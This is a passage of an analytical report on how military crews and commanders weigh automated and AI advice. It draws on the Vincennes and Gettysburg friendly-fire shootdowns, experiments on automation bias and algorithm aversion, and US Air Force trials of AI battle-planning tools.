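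Several operators later misremembered the aircraft as being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. Aegis recorded that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, the operators' matching accounts would have been very persuasive. The ship's report after the battle gave the target's height as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots, and the error reached the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account, in which the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing and inside it.

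Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since Rogers had other reasons to fire and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist's view seems more likely. Rogers already believed that the aircraft was an F-14 when he declined to fire at 20 miles. The main changes over the next minute or so were that it came closer and that people told him it was diving. The rules of engagement also required positive identification before firing, unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Fogarty called height one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no such intent.

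Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on Aegis data alone, he might not have fired. That limited claim is probably right. Rogers would have had no report of a Mode II reply or a descent, but he would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight at the ship from an airfield that fighters used.

### Doubts that did not reach the captain

One officer in the combat information centre noticed the aircraft slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare officer beside him that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. This was about two minutes before the ship fired, which left plenty of time to check the aircraft's altitude, but nobody seems to have done so.

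The officer had reported his conclusion, "possible COMAIR," without his evidence, which was that the aircraft was climbing. This gave Rogers one more possibility that he could not confirm or rule out by looking at his screen. Anyone with a readout could have confirmed a climb in a second or two, and a report of one would have contradicted the later reports of a descent. Rogers did not try to find out why the officer thought the aircraft might be commercial, and he was busy with the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

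The air-warfare officer was in the best position to catch the error, because he had a readout in front of him. He told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he trusted. The mistaken report contradicted earlier ones and came just before a decision to fire. Crowe thought that someone should have confirmed it, although he argued that nobody in a battle can double-check every report.

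Rogers had also unknowingly weakened a check on mistaken reports. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated the ship's own air defence. Fogarty found that the tactical information coordinator considered the replacement weak and began to act as a leader himself. The tactical information coordinator was then both the source of the mistaken reports and, in effect, the person who should have questioned them.

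About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two operators on the Sides recalled deciding it was a flight carrying pilgrims and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Another man on board described people yelling about a commercial aircraft. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

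His judgement was better than the one on the Vincennes, but it was also easier to make because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides. Besides the aircraft's course, his reasons were that he doubted an F-14 could do much damage to a ship, had detected no radar from the aircraft, and knew of similar earlier flights. He could have had all these reasons without recognising an airliner. The Sides did have correct heights and a Mode III reply, and its operators would have given a useful second opinion to Rogers, who had taken tactical command of the Sides a few minutes earlier. Fogarty's timeline records no message from the Sides passing on its crew's doubts.

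The task force commander agreed to the engagement and told the Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data of his own, so he relied on the same mistaken identification.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing missiles and drones at ships. It was the first cruiser of its class to complete a modernisation that included its air defences, according to *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, from the military news site TWZ. The Navy released its investigation a year after the shootdown, with names and many conclusions blacked out. TWZ's fuller account, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and a detailed report in Marine Corps Times describe what investigators found.

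The Gettysburg had worked with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. Its officers took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched at about 17:00 Greenwich time on 21 December. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which so surprised the Gettysburg's captain that he called his superiors.

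Several of the ship's sources of information were unreliable that night:

- Its IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, missed encrypted military ones, or failed to match replies with the right tracks.
- Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
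- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

A crew that knew about these faults could have allowed for them. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the combat information centre as the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. People on the ship also thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. They tagged two approaching Super Hornets as "unknown", and at least one was then identified as a cruise missile. Neither TWZ nor Marine Corps Times explains whether a person or the software made that identification.

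Invented numbers illustrate how much the hidden fault could matter. Suppose hostile objects never send a friendly reply, and working IFF gets one from 98% of friendly aircraft. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of hostility by 50. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, a silent track has an 85% chance of being hostile. If faulty equipment displays a reply from only 40% of friendly aircraft, a missing reply looks the same on the screen but multiplies the odds by less than 2. The chance then falls to about 16%, slightly below the threshold for firing in the earlier examples. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed also left the crew with hardly any innocent explanation for an object approaching in the dark.

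At about 23:25, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea, the crew of a Super Hornet on a refuelling mission watched a missile leave the Gettysburg. They assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The ship fired at a second jet about a minute later. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

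A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed at 23:25 that the supposed cruise missile had a blue symbol, which marks a friendly track. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the group's commander, gave no order to stop firing. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from other people, such as the aircrews.

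An immediate order might have prevented the second launch. It would probably not have saved the first jet, because the staff noticed the blue symbol at about the time the ship fired. No aircraft were lost in the rest of the five minutes, but only because the Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet. The wording of an order would also have mattered, because only "hold fire" is meant to stop missiles already in the air.

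U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone, including a superior, is about to make a mistake. Neither TWZ nor Marine Corps Times mentions anyone on the Gettysburg objecting before the first launch. It is hard to tell whether people kept quiet about their doubts or had none because the same false picture had convinced everyone in the room.

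The investigators judged the captain much more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that it was irresponsible and imprudent. Fogarty had called Rogers prudent on the information "available to and used by" him, a test that a captain can pass without ever looking at a correct display. Rogers would probably have failed the later test, because the correct height was on a console beside him.

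### Which of these was a disagreement with the machine

Three kinds of failure contributed to the two shootdowns, in different proportions:

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a correct display | The crew reported a descent while Aegis recorded a climb | No clear example on the cruiser |
| Trusting an incomplete or misleading display | The IFF indicator displayed a reply that probably came from another aircraft | Operators believed that IFF and Link 16 were working |
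| Failing to voice or hear dissent | One officer's doubt led to no check, and those on the Sides never arrived | Little backup on the cruiser, missed calls to stop, and a delay on the staff |

Only the Vincennes case is a true disagreement between people and a machine. The crew said that the aircraft was descending, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. But the people making the decision did not know about the disagreement. Rogers's air-warfare officer never compared the Aegis data with what his colleagues were telling him, though he did not distrust the system. It would therefore be wrong to call this algorithm aversion, because the decision-makers had not considered the system's data and rejected them.

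This error also differs from automation bias, although it resembles the weak form. The officer on the Vincennes did not check contrary evidence within easy reach, but he was following people instead of the system. Requiring crews to trust human judgement over the machine would have made this error more likely, while the opposite rule would not have helped the Gettysburg.

The Gettysburg's operators considered the jets unknown, as their displays showed. People elsewhere knew what the jets were, so the disagreement was between humans with different information. If the crew gave the missing IFF replies more weight than the faulty equipment justified, that fits the definition of automation bias. But they apparently did not know about the fault, and it is sensible to rely on equipment that normally works. The clearer failure was that people who knew about the fault had not told them.

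### What the Navy changed

The remedies after 1988 focused on displays and operators. Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show height and that the IFF indicator automatically follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate vital data from the rest. These changes suited what had gone wrong. Fogarty also wanted crews to practise against target drones flying like airliners, and asked the captain of the Vincennes to strengthen the air-defence post he had left to a junior officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans for modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, and no discipline for anyone. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

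After the Gettysburg shootdown, Navy officials told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It had discovered that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and was still working on the fixes in December 2025. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops surface-warfare tactics, was leading 15 training initiatives. The Navy had relieved Gettysburg's captain about a month after the incident, and the investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

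TWZ does not list the initiatives or report any results, so it is too early to say whether crews have become better at catching such mistakes. The spending on software is easier to connect to the shootdown, since working IFF would probably have identified both jets. But equipment will fail again in other ways, and fixing this fault does not ensure that the next shift will hear about a new one. Marine Corps Times reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted when he signed off on the investigation that he had not properly assessed the combined effect of the equipment faults and the group's limited practice. He thought that doing so would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

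## What experiments show about when people change their minds

Inquiries into shootdowns examine only the disagreements that ended badly, so they can't establish how often people follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Researchers can measure both in an experiment, because they know the right answer and decide when the advice will be wrong.

In the usual design, a person makes a judgement, receives advice, and then either keeps the first answer or changes it. If there are only two possible answers, such as "friendly" and "enemy", four situations can arise:

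| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer correct** | They agree, and the person should keep the answer | They disagree, and the person should keep the answer |
| **First answer wrong** | They disagree, and the person should change the answer | They agree, and both are wrong |

People can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong, because someone who was already right and keeps that answer is agreeing with the advice. Similarly, following wrong advice can introduce a mistake only if the first answer was right. Published counts do not always separate these cases.

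When people in an experiment answer before they receive advice, researchers can see what they thought without it. An air-defence crew, however, usually sees the system's label first. In the deadline experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people followed bad advice more often when they saw it before answering. Experiments in which people answer first may therefore underestimate how often a crew would follow a wrong label.

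### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this design with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to distinguishing features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, and then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In these ten images, some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

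After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst"
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether its recommendation was correct

In a ninth of the trials, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

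The task was hard. People correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Once the advice started, they changed their answer 23% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience using it, and score on a two-question quiz into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% at the top.

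These figures measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. The people who knew most about AI switched less than the beginners did, so the switching rate can't support both of Horowitz and Kahn's descriptions, of the beginners as averse to AI and of the most knowledgeable as more balanced. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

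An analysis in the paper's appendix is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. It counts how often people who did badly in practice changed a wrong answer to a right one on correct advice, or a right answer to a wrong one on incorrect advice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of these changes were improvements, roughly the same as if they had switched at random. Among those with the most, nearly 70% were improvements.

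People's success at the task also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is sensible, because people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public rather than people who might have to identify aircraft for an air-defence battery. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

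The match on age is a strength. *Leading the Convoy* compared how civilians and special-operations members chose between conflicting advice, but the civilians were students with an average age of 19, while the service members had an average age of 38. Any difference between the groups could come from age as easily as from military experience.

Kahn and her co-authors thought cadets might rely on AI either more or less than civilians. Officers who expect a fast, automated battlefield might delegate too readily, but cadets also study military technology and know they may one day use it in combat, which could make them rely on it less. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than the public would.

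To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice in the easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice, by the paper's count | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
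| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were no better at accepting correct advice, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that compares the groups while allowing for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice as high as the 3.9% and 9.0% because it includes only the trials with wrong advice, while those percentages are shares of all the trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong. If the advice was wrong in half the trials, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials, or 7.8%, and the public in 143 of about 796, or 18.0%. The small remaining differences are probably due to the model's adjustments and the loss of people who skipped some questions.

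The regression's figures are therefore more useful for predicting what a person will do when the system is wrong. They are still uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

### Did the cadets really reject so much good advice?

By the paper's count, the cadets rejected correct advice 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice, but the true ratio is probably much lower.

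Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials is too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of the trials, there should have been about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, but because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those. The 229 apparent rejections therefore almost certainly include many cases in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed with it, and the cadet had no reason to change it.

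The published figures allow a rough correction if we assume that half of the 516 trials had correct advice, that cadets were right at first as often as in practice, and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI supported.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 258 | 258 |
| AI agreed with the cadet | 199 | 59 |
| AI contradicted the cadet | 59 | 199 |
| Cadet then switched | 29 | 20 |
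| Cadet kept the first answer | 30 | 179 |
| Share who switched when contradicted | 49% | 10% |

On these assumptions, the cadets rejected correct advice 30 times and followed wrong advice 20 times. Rejecting correct advice is still the more common error, but by a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The cadets were probably less accurate in the test than in practice, since they had to hurry and could see less of each aircraft. If only 65% of their initial answers were right, they rejected correct advice about 61 times, or three times as often as they followed wrong advice.

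The correction also makes the cadets look more discerning. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their minds about half the time if it was right and about a tenth of the time if it was wrong. They were evidently checking the aircraft again instead of obeying or ignoring the AI.

Even when someone really does reject the AI's advice, algorithm aversion may not be the reason. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. A cadet who is fairly sure they saw a tapered wing may keep that answer no matter who disagrees.

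### Training, skill or something else

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education, including its teaching about AI, may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they say they can't prove it. The experiment did not assign who received training, and cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, including having been selected by the academy.

Two of the paper's results count against AI education as the main explanation. The cadets scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background, but in the regression this index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also less willing than the public to switch answers, by about the same margin whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, so their reluctance was apparently not specific to AI.

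A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They scored 77% in practice, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement, while the public's 52% was hardly better than guessing. A gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. Two people who both got four right could differ considerably in how well they understood the task, so skill may explain more of the gap than the regression shows.

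Another difficulty is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft is no easier in one year than in another. That is true, but people may still have become warier of an "AI algorithm". The similar gap for human advice is a better defence, because changing opinions of AI would not obviously make people less willing to listen to a human analyst.

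The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, a distinction the public largely ignored. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, but the description didn't predict whether the adviser was right, because correctness was random for both kinds of adviser.

The cadets also had mixed attitudes toward AI. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting and more likely to worry that it was dangerous. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

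The cadets' 8% may not apply to a battery in combat. The cadets had no lives to protect, no noise or fatigue, and no superior waiting for an answer. They could see the aircraft itself, whereas a Patriot crew sees a symbol that already reflects the software's interpretation. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always identified the aircraft before the adviser did.

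The adviser's poor accuracy may matter even more. It was wrong about half the time, and an attentive participant could notice this in the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A military system that is right 99 times in 100 gives its users much less practice at catching mistakes, and the cadets may become less cautious after months of correct recommendations.

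### Earlier tests of combat-identification aids

Research on soldiers' identification aids began well before the current interest in AI. One type of aid lets a soldier send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target, and equipment worn by a friendly soldier returns it. As with IFF, the lack of a return signal does not prove that the target is an enemy.

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) tested how people use imperfect automated aids. They had 91 college students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

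In this study, misuse meant relying on an aid too much, and disuse meant relying on it too little. The misuse rate was 27% and the disuse rate 13%, and misuse was more common however reliable the aid was. This is the opposite of the West Point result.

The difference between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. A camouflaged soldier is easy to miss, so a student who saw nothing could not be confident that nobody was there. In the easier West Point rounds, a participant could compare the wing and tail with a guide and find positive evidence that the AI was wrong. An air-defence crew may have either kind of evidence. A height reading may plainly contradict the system, but hearing nothing on a radio channel leaves more doubt, much as seeing no soldier did for the students.

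The students also kept relying too much on an aid that was right only 60% of the time. So people don't automatically become sceptical of a poor aid, at least when they have trouble checking it.

Few of these tests involved soldiers. In one exception, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* (2003), 12 military police wore goggles that reduced their vision during live-fire scenarios. Live fire is much closer to combat than a survey, but 12 people are too few to estimate how often soldiers in general would follow a wrong label.

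### When a person and a machine give conflicting advice

A commander often has a human adviser as well as a machine, and the two may disagree. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. This fits the West Point finding that cadets treated human and AI advice much alike, and suggests that some apparent algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to take advice.

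The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn mention research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions became more serious. But Pearson and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people who received conflicting human and automated advice relied more on the automation in riskier scenarios. The experiment had only 40 participants, and Pearson and colleagues doubted whether the human adviser's recommendations were consistent enough for a fair comparison. Neither result is strong enough to predict whether a captain who fears losing the ship will rely on the software or on a trusted officer.

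### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets have little experience of command. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, and to rate how much they would trust it.

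He used a conjoint experiment, which changes many features of a scenario at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. Every officer rated nine versions. They differed in the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, for example, and in how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. On a scale where 0 is strong distrust and 1 is strong trust, the average ratings included:

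| Feature | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 (moderate) | 0.70 (maximum) |
| Control | 0.59 (fully autonomous) | 0.68 (shared with a human) |
| Contribution to the mission | Lower at lesser contributions | 0.67 (high) |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect. The average rating fell to 0.47 at the highest number of deaths, and the drop between the lowest and highest numbers was almost three times as large as the gain from maximum precision. International regulation also raised trust. Where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) and which other countries had adopted it made little difference.

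In terms of the decision threshold, the officers' "trust" apparently combined how likely the system is to be right with how bad its mistakes would be. A system can therefore identify targets very reliably and still receive a low rating because of the harm it does.

Lushenko wrote in *Trust but verify* (2024) that service members question the merits of working with machines in a major war. The averages in the 2026 paper are mostly between 0.55 and 0.70, closer to mild trust than to rejection. Individual officers varied, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

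The survey can't show whether these officers would follow an AI that contradicted them, because they rated technologies on paper, received no recommendation and made no decision they could revise. Lushenko also notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His results are better evidence of which systems officers would agree to adopt than of how they would use one during a missile attack.

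### Learning the wrong lesson from a defeat

In most of these experiments, each decision is independent of the others, but a commander in battle makes a series of decisions, sees the result later, and has to work out which advice caused a bad outcome. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval computer game.

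Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's carrier. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued. Aircraft could fly for only two minutes, so a player who launched them all at once had none left for later attacks. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

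The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared. Players generally scored better if they waited and sent defenders gradually, so they sometimes needed to overrule this advice. The timing of their own attack on the enemy carrier mattered less.

After a bad result, many players changed the less important decision, when to attack. Those who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game but defended the same way. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed the defeat on too few defenders and held aircraft back from the attack, without reconsidering how they used the defenders they had. After good results, players mostly kept their attack timing. Heavy defeats also made them more cautious overall.

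A crew that loses confidence in its system after an accident could make the same mistake, for example by starting to question every missile warning when the real fault was a broken IFF link. The Patriot units responded to the loss of the Tornado in a partly similar way. They put the launchers on standby and left the software in automatic mode.

The game is only tentative evidence for this. Parakh and Feigh chose the best strategy because it scored well, but did not prove that it was best. They also varied the difficulty between games, and players did worse in the harder ones, so a bad score did not always mean a bad decision. They collected players' own explanations but did not analyse them for this paper, so the account of why players changed their attack is a plausible guess. Because every player had 30 seconds, the experiment cannot show whether more time would have helped them find the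 real cause.

### The commoner error and the deadlier one

When people answer first and then hear from an adviser, rejecting correct advice appears to be the more common error. The West Point comparison supports this even after the rough correction, and so does the experiment by Merritt and colleagues. The volunteers in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments also gave too little weight to a very accurate aid. The students searching for camouflaged soldiers are the main exception, and their task may resemble some air-defence decisions more closely than the other tasks do.

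How often people make each error also depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that people reject an aid's advice 13% of the time when it is right and accept it 27% of the time when it is wrong, rates taken from Dzindolet and colleagues. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, people would reject good advice about 12 times in 100 decisions and accept bad advice about 3 times. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the same rates would lead them to reject good advice about 8 times and accept bad advice about 11 times. Users of a very accurate system can therefore reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, even if they are quite likely to trust the system when it is wrong.

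Neither count shows which error kills more people. Mistakes in the aircraft task carried no penalty, but in combat the harm from a mistake depends on what the advice was and whether the crew has a chance to recover.

As an invented example, suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 950 are correct. Crews reject 38 of the correct ones and follow 25 of the wrong ones, firing on 25 friendly aircraft. Assume that a missile that gets through does five times as much harm as a wrong shot. If another ship or a second shot stops 36 of the 38 missiles that the crews did not fire on, the two that get through do as much harm as 10 wrong shots, which is less than the harm from the 25 actual wrong shots. If nothing else can stop the 38 missiles, they do as much harm as 190 wrong shots. The rejections do more harm than the wrong shots once more than five missiles get through.

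Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 is closer to the first case, since all three deaths came from acting on wrong classifications and none from holding fire. The same crews and software could easily have had the opposite record in a campaign with heavier missile attacks and fewer friendly flights.

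## Disagreements over plans and targets

A commander and a decision-support system can favour different plans that are both sound, so a commander who rejects the system's plan in favour of another sound one has not made a mistake. This differs from a disagreement over whether an aircraft is hostile or friendly, in which the crew and its system can't both be right.

Sometimes the commander objects that the plan would fail, perhaps because the aircraft lack the fuel to get home, and somebody can check that. But the commander may also agree that the plan would work and object to the harm it would cause. Suppose software compares three attacks on a mobile launcher parked beside a village. It scores each plan by taking its percentage chance of success and subtracting a penalty for each expected civilian death.

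| Plan | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Score (penalty of 1) | Score (penalty of 5) | Score (penalty of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a large missile now | 90% | 4 | 86 | 70 | −10 |
| Send an aircraft with a smaller bomb | 80% | 1 | 79 | 75 | 55 |
| Wait until the launcher leaves the village | 60% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each plan ranks first at one of the three penalties, even though the estimates stay the same. The penalty has the same role as the two costs in the decision threshold, so whoever sets it makes part of the commander's choice. If the penalty is 1 and the screen shows only the top-ranked plan, a commander who would rather wait sees only a missile strike to approve or refuse, and can't tell that the software considered waiting and ranked it last.

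### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight, and build tools to help them with simulated problems. Six companies and one in-house team took part in both DASH-2 and DASH-3.

The DASH-2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for an already identified target. According to the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, machines answered in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

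Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But he said its plans were not always completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

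Henley also reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It is encouraging that the fix was so small, but it also means that one fault caused at least two thirds of the bad recommendations, so plans from the same tool do not succeed or fail independently. Ten independent plans, each with a 70% chance of working, would almost never all fail, but ten plans from a tool that ignores cloud may all depend on the same sensor, which is useless on an overcast day.

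In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action. They might have to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft after damage to their home base, or protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
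| Share that were "viable and tactically valid" | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% figure is hard to interpret because neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* defines "viable and tactically valid" or explains who scored the plans and whether the scorers knew which ones came from software. The figure also comes from a single tool, and the Air Force gave no results for the others, so the comparison is between the best tool and people in general. The best group of people may have done much better than 48%, and a typical tool may have done much worse than 97%.

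Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. He had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them and about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered the new information, while the best software retained it accurately. The company behind the winning tool had also reworked all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use.

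The result still matters because a staff in a real crisis can face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, though it might not have a software company on hand to clean up the data first. The DASH-3 simulation also did not fully include weather, which the software had handled badly in DASH-2, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

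None of these accounts reports how often operators overruled a tool, or whether they were right to. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more, even though some of their plans were only "about 80% solutions". This suggests that people had to finish or correct some plans. Her growing trust is a good sign only if operators kept catching the bad ones. The Air Force could measure this with a test similar to Horowitz and Kahn's, which used pictures of aircraft. It could plant faults in some plans, then count how many the operators corrected and how many sound plans they spoiled.

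### Newer trials and faster tools

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in a trial called MASH. One identified objects, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the software, the team could complete five or six in that time. A week's practice may explain part of the improvement. Ohlund said that early trends matched the previous trials but that analysis was still under way.

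Linking tools can also cause a good option to be lost, because each tool can work only with what the previous one passes on. If each of three tools keeps the best option 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, that option reaches the commander only about 73% of the time.

In another DASH trial in July, tools had to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, mentions data on the operators' workload. Neither reports what share of the plans were viable or how often the tools were overruled. Ohlund wants the trials to move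 towards problems with "no perfect answer". This would be more realistic, but it would make a viability percentage harder to interpret, since two good officers could score the same plan differently.

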